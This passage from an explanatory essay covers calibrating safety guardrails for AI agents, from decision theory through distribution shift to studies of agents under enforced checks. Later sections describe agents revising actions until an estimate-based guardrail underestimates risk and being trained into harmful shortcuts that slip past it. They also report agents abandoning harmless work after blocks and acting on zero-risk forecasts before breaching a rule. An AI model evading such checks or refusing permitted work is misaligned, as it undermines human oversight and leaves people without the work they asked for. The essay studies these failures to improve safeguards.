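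If the governor relies on the same estimate, the decision has to be the same, because multiplying every gain and loss by a thousand doesn't change which is larger. But the governor hesitates, and Hill argues that this is reasonable because an estimate that is good enough for a decision about a factory may not be good enough for one with much graver consequences.

Hill puts numbers on this with an urn of a million balls, each red or blue. The governor knows for certain that at most 10,000 are red. Advisers who haven't been able to count them estimate that at most ten are. The last two columns show the lowest expected value of each bet, first if the governor trusts the advisers and then if the governor relies only on what is certain:

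| Bet | Blue ball | Red ball | At most 10 red | Up to 10,000 red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, like the factory | +$10,000 | −$1 million | +$9,989.90 | −$100 |
| Large, like the crop | +$10 million | −$1 billion | +$9,989,900 | −$100,000 |

Someone who always trusts the advisers takes both bets, and someone who never does refuses both. Hill's governor trusts them only for the small bet, so the governor takes the first and refuses the second.

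### From stakes to a set of probabilities

Hill represents a person's beliefs as a series of nested sets of probability functions, each of which gives a probability for every event. The smallest set contains the person's best estimates. Each larger set adds less plausible functions, so fewer claims are true under every function in it, but the person can be more confident in those that are. In the urn example, "at most ten balls are red" is true under every function in a small set, and "at most 10,000 are red" is true under every function even in the largest.

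A second ingredient, D, assigns a set to each level of stakes, and higher stakes never get a smaller set. The person then judges each option by its lowest expected value under any function in the assigned set:

value of an option = minimum, over every p in D(stakes), of Σ p(s) × u(s)

Here s runs over the possible states of the world, and u(s) is how good the option's outcome would be in that state. The person chooses the option with the highest value.

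Statistical confidence intervals can supply the sets. In another of Hill's examples, the 95% confidence interval for a reactor component's chance of failure runs from 0.0002 to 0.0005, and the 99% interval runs from 0.00005 to 0.00065. An engineer might use the 95% interval for a smelting plant and so plan for a 0.0005 chance of failure. For a nuclear plant, they might insist on 99% confidence or more and plan for a chance of at least 0.00065.

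In a guardrail, each theory supplies one probability function. Lowering α adds theories to the plausible set without removing any, so the sets for different values of α are nested. Choosing a set for each level of stakes therefore means choosing a value of α, with lower values for higher stakes. Hill's sets also contain every weighted average of their members, but the averages don't change the worst case, because an average can't be worse than the worst of the functions averaged.

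### One update in an office and a hospital

Suppose an agent wants to install a software update, and has three theories about it:

| Theory | Posterior weight | Probability of failure | Weight ÷ (own weight + weight of likelier theories) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound update | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Minor conflict | 0.098 | 0.001 | 0.098 |
| Hidden fault | 0.002 | 0.20 | 0.002 |

In an office, a successful update is worth $100 and a failure costs $10,000. In a hospital, both figures are a thousand times as large, at $100,000 and $10 million. The cost rule gives the same harm threshold in both places, 100 ÷ 10,100, or about 0.0099.

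Suppose the developer sets α at 0.01 for the office and 0.001 for the hospital. In the office, the hidden-fault theory doesn't count and the highest remaining forecast is 0.001, so the update is worth at least $89.90 and the guardrail allows it. In the hospital, all three theories count and the highest forecast is 0.20, which would make the update worth −$1.92 million, so the guardrail blocks it. With the same α in both places, the guardrail would either allow both updates or block both.

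### What the developer still has to choose

Hill measures the stakes of an option by its worst possible outcome, but says that other measures may be just as reasonable, such as the best outcome, the gap between best and worst, or the worst outcome among all the options available. The choice of measure can change whether an option counts as high-stakes. For example, a free lottery ticket has low stakes when measured by its worst outcome but high stakes when measured by the gap.

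Measuring the stakes by the worst outcome is awkward for an agent, because almost any command on a hospital's network could conceivably lead to a disaster. Almost every command would then have the highest stakes, and the guardrail would apply its lowest α even to a routine email. A developer could consider only plausible disasters, but deciding which ones are plausible requires a plausibility threshold, which the stakes were meant to set. One of Hill's alternatives avoids this circularity by measuring the stakes as the chance of an outcome below some fixed level, always calculated with the same set of probability functions.

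The model also doesn't determine how quickly α should fall. In *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making* (Hill, 2018), two people with identical beliefs consider a billion-dollar bet on drawing black from an urn of unknown composition. Ann allows for any probability of black from 0 to 1, while Bob allows only for 0.25 to 0.75. Hill sees this as a difference in values, since Bob is more willing to rely on beliefs he isn't sure of. Two developers with the same evidence could likewise choose different values of α without either making a factual mistake.

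Hill (2019), in *Confidence in Belief, Weight of Evidence and Uncertainty Reporting*, therefore has experts supply the nested sets and policymakers decide how much confidence each decision needs. To make sure both groups mean the same thing by "high confidence", he proposes a common scale based on draws from an urn of 20 red and blue balls. If half the draws are red, more draws justify more confidence that the chance of red is at least 40%, so people can state a confidence level as a number of draws.

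A risk budget can supply the missing function when combined with the theorem from Bengio and colleagues. Under that theorem, the true theory stays in the plausible set with probability at least 1 − δ if α is below δ times that theory's prior weight. Suppose this weight is at least 0.1, and the developer accepts an expected loss of $1,000 per deployment from dropping the true theory. If the worst loss can happen only once, δ can be 0.1 in the office and 0.0001 in the hospital. α can then be just under 0.01 in the office and just under 0.00001 in the hospital, in inverse proportion to the stakes.

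This result depends on the budget staying at $1,000. If the hospital accepted a thousand times as much expected loss because its benefits were a thousand times as large, δ and α would be the same in both places. A developer who wants α to fall with the stakes therefore has to explain why the budget shouldn't grow with the benefits.

### An early test in the opposite direction

Loui tested a rule that varied confidence with the stakes in *Evidential Reasoning in a Network Usage Prediction Testbed*, long before Hill's paper. The online copy dates from 2013, but its latest citation is from 1987, which places the experiment in the late 1980s.

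The test used a network of shared computers. A program received up to 60 snapshots of who was using which machine, then bet on facts about a new snapshot, such as whether a particular user was logged on. It used similar snapshots to calculate an interval for the probability. For a bet that broke even at a probability of 0.1, for example, the program took one side if the whole interval was above 0.1, took the other side if it was all below, and abstained if the interval included 0.1.

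A higher confidence level gives wider intervals, and so more abstentions. Loui compared two fixed levels with a rule that moved between them according to the size of the lottery:

| Confidence level | Net winnings, as a share of the best score | Gains ÷ losses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 50% | 4.0 |
| 0.9 | 47% | 4.8 |
| Between 0.7 and 0.9 | 54% | 5.3 |

The varying level did best on both measures, but the test covered only 40 queries, and relative results usually took about 50 to settle. Loui called the result prima facie evidence and said it needed much more investigation.

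It also doesn't support Hill's rule, because Loui's program used *lower* confidence for larger lotteries. Loui doesn't give a reason in that paper, but an earlier one, *Interval-Based Decisions for Reasoning Systems* (Loui, Feldman and Kyburg, 1985), suggests an explanation. It addresses the problem that cautious intervals can be too wide to settle a choice. In its example, someone has eaten four berries of a certain kind, all good, and wonders whether to eat another. At 99% confidence, the chance that the next one is good lies between 0.35 and 1, which is too wide to decide. At 75% confidence, it lies between 0.75 and 1, and eating is clearly better than risking hunger. The paper recommends starting with the most cautious interval and narrowing it only until it settles the choice.

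On this view, indecision is more harmful when the lottery is larger, because a program that abstains gives up a larger possible gain and large lotteries count most towards net winnings. Hill's measure of stakes counts only the worst outcome, so a missed gain doesn't raise it. His rule suits cases where doing nothing is safe, while Loui's suits cases where it wastes a good opportunity.

Loui and colleagues limited how far someone should relax according to the odds of a bet, not its size. At odds of 20 to 1, they would tolerate less than a 5% chance of error. In both the office and the hospital, the update risks $100 for every $1 it might gain, so the same reasoning would allow less than about a 1% chance of error in either.

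Blocking can also be dangerous, as in Lu and Bengio's example of a security patch. Hill's rule can handle this because it evaluates every option, including inaction, by its own worst case. A guardrail that lowered α for the proposed action but treated blocking as harmless could make the hospital less safe.

### The Bayesian objection

In this debate, a Bayesian gives each event a single probability and chooses the action with the highest expected value. On this view, the hospital's guardrail is an expensive mistake. The average forecast of failure is 0.000588, so the update has an expected loss of $5,880 and an expected gain of about $99,900. This calculation already includes the $10 million at stake and counts the hidden fault in proportion to its weight, which accounts for $4,000 of the expected loss. If the weights are accurate, blocking a thousand such updates would prevent fewer than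 one failure on average and give up about $94 million net.

A theory just below the cut-off has no influence, as in the database example, so a cut-off can even make the guardrail less cautious than averaging over all the theories would. Suppose another update would save the hospital only $1,000. One theory, with a weight of 0.0005, predicts certain failure, and the others put the risk at 1 in 100,000. The expected loss is about $5,100, so a Bayesian would refuse the update. A guardrail with α at 0.001 drops the first theory, estimates a loss of $100 and installs the update.

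Bayesians also object that stakes have no bearing on the facts. The update is no more likely to contain a fault because a hospital is installing it, and the wind is no stronger because the pollen is modified. They give the same advice even without firm probabilities. *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making* (Hill, 2025) quotes the philosopher John Broome's reply to people who despair of finding such probabilities for climate change: "Stick with expected value theory".

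### Hill's reply

Hill agrees that stakes shouldn't alter belief, and in his model they don't. The nested sets are the same for every decision, and the stakes affect only which set the person relies on. The hidden-fault theory likewise has a weight of 0.002 in both the office and the hospital. This answers the objection that the rule confuses wishes with facts.

The usual argument that only Bayesian beliefs are rational relies on a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that someone would accept one by one but that together guarantee a loss. The argument assumes that a person would buy and sell a bet at the same price, and that this price is proportional to the stakes. Hill rejects both assumptions. If you know only that an urn of 100 balls has at least 10 black ones, you might refuse to pay more than $100,000 for a bet that pays $1 million on black, but be willing to pay well over 10 cents for one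 that pays $1.

People who follow Hill's rule are also safe from Dutch books. Because the sets are nested, some probability function belongs to all of them. By that function, every bet the person accepts is at least fair, so the bets together can't guarantee a loss. In a guardrail, the heaviest theory provides this function, because it passes at every value of α.

Avoiding a certain loss is a weak test, though, because even a guardrail that blocked everything would pass it. Some also argue that rules like Hill's go wrong over a sequence of decisions. Hill cites attempts to refute these arguments, and adds that the Bayesian account's difficulties with severe uncertainty would outweigh any advantage it has in sequential decisions.

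His stronger argument is about the amount of evidence. Suppose a doctor thinks two patients each have a two-thirds chance of a disease that calls for invasive treatment. The first patient's test results all agree, while the second patient's contradict each other. A Bayesian has to recommend the same treatment for both, but it doesn't seem irrational to be more careful with the second.

The argument is weaker for a guardrail with exact posterior weights. Hill criticises models that put precise probabilities on probability functions, because anyone who has such numbers could use them to take a weighted average of the functions. His own model needs only a ranking of the functions by plausibility. The Bayesian objection to a cut-off succeeds in the bandit experiment, where every weight was exact.

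### When the weights are unreliable

Outside a simulation, the weights given to models may be too unreliable to use for averaging. *Making confident decisions with model ensembles* applies Hill's approach to hurricane insurance. One leading modelling firm averages 13 models, some of which rest on incompatible theories of why hurricane activity rises and falls. Modellers typically set these weights by checking how well each model reproduces past storms, but the standard US database contains only about 300 storms, a third of them major. UK rules require insurers to hold enough capital to fail no more than once in 200 years, but at most 120 years of the record are usable.

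The weights also depend on how the modellers score accuracy, and experts disagree about how to do that. Insurers distrust the averages enough to multiply them by a safety factor, but they have no principled way to choose the factor. In *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain*, Bradley (2025) concludes that averaging is reliable only if the uncertainty is known to be small, the data are plentiful and different scoring methods give similar results. Bradley also notes that even with Hill's approach, someone has to decide how many of the projections to consider.

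Some experimental evidence supports distrusting precise probabilities. In a betting simulation reported in *Choosing Among Interpretations of Probability*, a player who used confidence intervals often earned more than a Bayesian player while placing fewer bets, though the experiment's setup may explain part of the difference.

In the update example, a Bayesian would stop installing the update if the hidden-fault theory had a weight of about 0.049 instead of 0.002. A learned estimate of such a small weight could easily be wrong by that factor of 24. If the developer thinks the estimates could be up to 50 times too low, any theory like this one with an estimated weight above about 0.001 (0.049 ÷ 50) might be enough to make the update not worth installing, which is a reason to set α at 0.001.

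But the cut-off depends on the same unreliable weights. If the network puts the hidden fault at 0.0002, the theory drops out even at α = 0.001. Loui and colleagues warned that a small error in such a probability can change a decision, just as an error in an ordinary probability can. A low α protects only against errors up to a certain size, which someone has to estimate.

The argument from unreliable weights also gives the same α for the office and the hospital, because the weight at which the update becomes a bad bet is the same in both. By itself, it supports a cut-off, but not one that falls as the stakes rise.

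The stakes do affect how much is worth spending to find out more. If the weights are right, an inspection that revealed for certain whether the update had a hidden fault would be worth up to $3,840 to the hospital and $3.84 to the office. A Bayesian would therefore also check more carefully in the hospital, without using a cut-off.

A variant of Hill's model leads to the same practice. In *Incomplete preferences and confidence* (Hill, 2016), people have no settled preference between two options if they aren't confident enough for the stakes. In the hospital, two plausible theories favour installing the update and one favours waiting, so a guardrail built this way would give no verdict and could refer the update to an engineer for inspection. In the office, both theories plausible enough to count favour installing it, so the guardrail would let the agent go ahead.

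## When deployment differs from the calibration data

A threshold chosen on held-out calibration data keeps harm within the budget only while the cases in deployment resemble that data. A change that ends this resemblance is called a *distribution shift*. It can come from new users, new tools, new attacks or a new version of the agent.

Suppose a developer calibrates a guardrail on 10,000 proposed actions, 500 of them harmful. The guardrail blocks 80% of the harmful ones and lets 100 through, which exactly meets a budget of 1%. With the same cut-off, the next 10,000 proposals could go much worse:

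| Change in use | Harmful proposals | Share of them blocked | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 80% | 1% |
| Harm becomes more common | 1,500 | 80% | 3% |
| Harmful actions score lower | 500 | 40% | 3% |
| Both | 1,500 | 40% | 9% |

If harmful actions score lower, the guardrail blocks 200 of them instead of 400. A developer who tracks only the number of blocks might conclude that the agent has become safer.

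Rahman and colleagues prove that, after a shift, the harm rate is at most the budget plus the *total variation distance* between the old and new data. This distance is the smallest share of cases that would have to change to turn one into the other. When harm becomes more common in our example, 10% of cases change from harmless to harmful, so the limit is 11%, although the real rate is 3%. To guarantee even a 2% limit, the developer would have to know that no more than 1% of cases had changed.

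Even a mild change in the mix of familiar cases can make a system exceed its risk budget more often. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested models that either answered multiple-choice science questions or abstained, with a budget of 10% wrong answers. With the original mix of easy and hard questions, the standard method exceeded the budget in 9% to 11% of trials. After a mild change in the mix, it exceeded the budget in up to 47% of trials.

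### Drift in an agent's documents and tools

*ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) deals with agents that look things up, call tools and then answer. The final answer can look fine even if the agent relied on the wrong document, and a score based on the answer alone misses this. ToolChain-CRC therefore gives each step a risk score from 0 to 1 and combines the step scores into one score for the whole run. For example, step scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.496. ToolChain-CRC then calibrates a cut-off on whole runs, much as CARB does on whole tasks.

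To adjust for drift, the method gives more weight to calibration runs that resemble the current ones in features such as the request, the retrieved text and the tool calls. Unequal weights leave less evidence, which the *effective sample size* measures. If ten runs out of 1,000 share all the weight equally, the effective sample size is 10. The method also adds a safety margin:

margin = √(ln(m ÷ δ) ÷ (2 × effective sample size)) + L × distance

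Here m is the number of cut-offs the developer chooses among. The developer subtracts the square root from the target before choosing a cut-off, to allow for bad luck in the calibration sample. The other term allows for the remaining difference between the calibration runs and the current ones, and it raises the theorem's upper bound on the harm rate.

Even without drift, the margin can be as large as the target. With 100 cut-offs, δ = 0.05 and an effective sample of 1,000 runs, the square-root term is about 0.062, so measured harm has to stay below 1.8% to meet an 8% target. With fewer than about 600 effective runs, no cut-off qualifies. The effective sample in Opoku and Banahene's live test averaged about 321 runs, so with these settings the theorem couldn't have supported their 8% target.

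The drift term assumes that the harm rate changes by at most L for each unit of distance. Opoku and Banahene estimate L from differences among past runs, taking a high percentile rather than the maximum. They measure distance between the average features of the two groups, which can only understate the full difference. If half the requests became easier and half harder, the averages might not move. The features could also miss the failure, for instance if a price tool started returning yesterday's prices in the usual format. Opoku and Banahene therefore describe the margin as something to report and audit, not as an exact guarantee.

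They compared the method with a cut-off based on the final answer alone and with a fixed cut-off for whole runs. After the shift, the shares of runs that went ahead despite a failure were:

| Test | Final answer only | Whole run, fixed cut-off | ToolChain-CRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tool chain | 10.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| Simulated retrieval and tools | 10.4% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Live agent | 35.5% | 22.9% | 5.5% |

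In the simulations, nearly all the improvement came from scoring the whole run. Adapting to drift made a large difference only in the live test. The agent in that test searched public text passages and used a counting tool, but did not call a commercial language model.

ToolChain-CRC stopped 86.4% of the live runs after the shift. That was mostly justified, because retrieval failed in 91.4% of them. Only 5.5% of all runs went ahead and contained a failure, but only 13.6% went ahead at all, so about 40% of those contained a failure.

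Opoku and Banahene also checked the margin on shifted data. Its median was 0.675, far too large for the theorem to give a useful guarantee. The measured harm rate was only 0.3%, but the safeguard had stopped 97.7% of runs, so the rate could not have exceeded 2.3% however bad the scores were.

### A shift caused by a new version of the agent

Retraining an agent directly shifts the data, because the new version chooses different actions and creates different situations. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that the developer can calculate this shift. An agent's *policy* gives the probability of each action in each situation, and the developer knows these probabilities for both versions.

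Suppose a file-cleaning agent archives 90% of old files and deletes 10%, while a new version would delete half. Archiving never causes harm and 5% of deletions do, so the new version would raise the harm rate from 0.5% to 2.5%, which exceeds the budget of 1%.

The method caps each action's new probability at β times its old probability, then rescales the results to add up to 1. With β = 2, it caps deletion at 20% and leaves archiving at 50%, which rescale to about 29% and 71%. Other caps give policies between the two versions:

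| Cap (β) | Files deleted | True harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 0.83% |
| 1.25 | 20% | 1% |
| 2 | 28.6% | 1.43% |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5% |

The developer doesn't know the true harm rates, but can estimate them from the old version's records. Suppose these contain 999 actions, including 100 deletions, of which five were harmful. A cap of 1.25 would double the share of deletions, so each recorded deletion counts twice. The method also treats the next action as a harmful deletion, bringing the total to six, so the estimate is 6 × 2 = 12 harms in about 1,000 actions, or 1.2%. With a cap of 1, each deletion counts 1.67 times and the estimate is just under 1%, so the agent may delete about 17% of files.

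The harm rate doesn't always rise as the cap loosens. If the new version slightly favours a harmful action and strongly favours a harmless one, loosening the cap may first raise the harm rate and then lower it as the harmless action becomes more common. Suppose the estimates for four successively looser caps are 0.6%, 0.9%, 1.6% and 0.8%, and only the third exceeds the budget. Prinster and colleagues start from the safest cap and stop before the first one that exceeds the budget, so they choose the second. Choosing the loosest cap with an estimate within the budget would select the fourth, whose estimate might be low only by chance.

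If harm does not rise steadily as the cap is raised, the theorem's limit on harm is slightly above the budget, by an amount that depends on how much the chosen cap would change if one calibration case were different. If the average change were 0.2%, a 1% budget would give a limit of about 1.2%.

The theorem also assumes that the starting policy's risk is already within the budget, that the mix of situations is stable, and that the weights are exact. In practice, Prinster and colleagues only approximate the weights. An agent's actions change the situations it meets later in a task, but a developer could in principle treat the whole task as one action. The cap would then be very restrictive, because the ratios multiply across steps. With 25 steps, a cap of 2 on the whole task allows an increase of only about 3% per step.

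Prinster and colleagues tested the search rule by itself on medical answers, removing doubtful claims to limit the share of false ones among those that remained. It met every target and kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives. They tested the full method in three other settings:

- When a program chose which data to learn from, the method kept unusable choices within a 20% limit on three datasets. In some cases, the program also learned to predict better than it did without the limit.
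- When a small language model designed sequences in a simplified version of protein engineering, over 80% of its designs soon became infeasible without control. The method held the rate to the chosen limit, and limits above 60% slightly improved the best design.
- In a search for the highest point of a mathematical function, it kept violations well below a 40% limit, with similar or better results than a standard method that exceeded the limit.

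These limits are far looser than anyone would accept for payments or deletions. In these tests, a violation usually just wasted an attempt. With a 1% budget, the agent could make little use of an action its safe predecessor almost never took, because the records would contain few examples of it.

### Agents that read a risk forecast

A guardrail can itself cause a shift if the agent reads its verdicts. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied guardrails that forecast an action's consequences. They used four language models as agents in two simulated environments, one for digital office work and one for household tasks.

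Each agent worked under three conditions. In one, it received no forecasts. In another, it could ask for a forecast as advice and then do as it liked. In the third, the guardrail checked every eligible action, blocked those it judged too risky and returned feedback so that the agent could revise them. The same model normally played both agent and forecaster. The table gives a safety score out of 100 for the digital work, and the percentage of household tasks that the agent completed with confirmed safety:

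| Agent | Digital: no forecast | Digital: advice | Digital: enforced | Household: no forecast | Household: advice | Household: enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 23.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 20.4 | 20.0 | 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 28.3 | 28.9 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 27.5 | 22.0 | 26.0 |

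Enforced checks made all four agents 3 to 10 points safer in the digital work. GLM's completion score fell by 8 points and GPT's by 5, while Gemini's didn't change. In the household tasks, only Gemini clearly benefited. Enforcement also used about six times as many tokens as running without a forecast in the digital work, and three times as many in the household tasks.

Advice had much less effect. Qwen's safety score in the digital tasks fell by 3 to 6 points with each of three forecasters. Agents asked for a forecast in 25% to 47% of digital tasks and usually changed their next action afterwards, but at most 20% of the recorded outcomes were corrections from unsafe to safe. Some of the differences in the table are probably due to chance. For example, GPT's rate of safe completion in the household tasks was 5.5 points lower when advice was available, even though it never asked for a forecast.

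The forecasts were unreliable. In a separate test, seven forecasting models often had high overall accuracy while missing many risky actions, especially when predicting several steps ahead. A forecast of zero risk is therefore weak evidence that an action is safe.

In three recorded cases, an agent took such a forecast as confirmation of an action it had already prepared. One agent called a compliance filing irreversible and asked for a forecast. It received a risk score of zero and filed the report, and the benchmark recorded a breach of an access rule. Another filed a dispute after a zero-risk forecast, in a run that also contained a breach. The third published a report after earlier checks had supported publication, and its run contained no violation. Zhao and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often this happens or whether the agents would have acted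 differently without the forecast.

Enforcement could also fail because the harm threshold was too high. In one household task, the guardrail stopped an agent from pouring water near a live power strip and returned an instruction to switch the strip off first. The simulation didn't allow that, so the agent proposed pouring again. The forecaster then estimated the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, so the guardrail allowed the unsafe action.

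Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the content of the feedback mattered. When they replaced the explanations with irrelevant text but kept the risk judgments, Qwen's safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6 and its completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9. When they reversed the judgments as well, safety rose to 90.1 and completion fell to 13.7. An agent can break few rules simply because it completes few tasks, which is why *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a study of model decisions under shift, recommends reporting violations together with the share of cases a system handles.

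### Silent blocks and readable verdicts

If a guardrail shows its verdicts to the agent instead of blocking actions silently, the agent can use them when deciding how to act. Suppose an agent's own caution stops half of its harmful plans, and the guardrail blocks 80% of the rest, so 10% get through. If the agent drops its own caution whenever the guardrail would approve an action, 20% get through. A guardrail calibrated to a 1% harm rate on records in which the agent saw no verdicts would then allow 2%, even with the same scores and cut-off.

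Explaining a block can still be useful. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) checked tool calls against formal rules and compared a bare refusal with one that named the broken rule and gave a hint. Across five Qwen models, the explanation cut blocked calls from 983 to 719, because the agents repeated fewer forbidden calls. The number of blocked actions that agents later carried out properly rose from 34 to 48. Task success rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, though that difference could be due to chance.

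Agents also sometimes give up after a block. In *AgentGuard* (2026), reviewers examined 300 guarded runs of a coding agent and found 129 safety gains and 32 adverse effects. In 55 runs, the agent did not finish harmless work that it could have done.

Explaining a block is less risky in LEANGUARD than in a guardrail based on estimates, because rewording a call cannot get it past an exact rule. An agent facing a guardrail based on estimates can keep revising an action until the guardrail underestimates its risk. The evidence favours explaining blocks and hiding low risk scores from the agent, but none of these studies tested that combination.

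### Actions that the estimator misjudges

An agent can exploit a guardrail's errors without reading any scores or intending to deceive anyone. Suppose a task has ten harmful shortcuts, each of which saves time, and the guardrail misses each one with probability 5%. If the errors are independent and the agent takes any shortcut that gets through, it does harm in 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of such tasks. A test on randomly chosen shortcuts would still show a miss rate of 5%.

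Prinster and colleagues relate this to the *optimizer's curse*, in which the option with the best estimate is often the most overestimated, even if the estimates are right on average. Training makes this worse if the agent earns more reward when a harmful shortcut passes the guardrail. The agent learns to propose that kind of shortcut more often, so the guardrail receives more of the cases it judges badly.

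Calibrating on the actions the trained agent proposes corrects for this, because the sample then contains the errors the agent has found. That calibration is no longer enough once the agent resumes learning, because the next version may find other errors.

### When recalibration is enough

Recalibrating works well once a change is complete. Salem and colleagues report that it can restore their method's guarantees after the prompt changes. Rahman and colleagues prove that labelled cases from the new conditions remove the extra term in their limit. For an agent, those cases have to come from the current version, with the same tools and access to the guardrail's verdicts that it has in deployment.

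Slow drift may need only regular adjustment. Kotte tested a method that moves the cut-off after each labelled outcome, and under gradual drift it reduced violations of the target from 60% to 4%. But when models moved to a different dataset, where their ordinary error rate was above the target, both this method and a fixed cut-off missed the target in 14 of 16 cases. The method also adjusts after harm has happened, so it's a poor fit for irreversible actions.

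A developer can prepare for some shifts. *SHIFT-JEV* calibrated one threshold on ordinary data and another on data altered to imitate a shift, then applied the stricter one. This gave the fewest violations, but the paper describes the result as a pattern noticed only after the experiments were run, which still needs confirmation.

Unexpected shifts take time to detect. ToolChain-CRC includes an alarm that uses the same supermartingale argument as the bandit's theorem to keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most δ. If the budget is 1%, the true harm rate has risen to 3% and δ is 0.05, any alarm of this kind needs at least 230 labelled actions on average to detect the change, and about seven of those actions would be harmful.

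After a known change, the developer can't claim to meet the old budget until they have recalibrated, unless there is a proven limit on the size of the shift. In the meantime, they can keep the old version running, require human approval or block more actions. If the agent always changes again before they have labelled enough cases, they can never claim to meet the budget. A company that updates its agent every month and labels 1,000 actions between updates can support a budget of about 0.1% at best. Supporting the limit of one in 500,000 for misdirected payments, derived earlier from a company's own error rate, would take more than 40 years of labelling at that pace.
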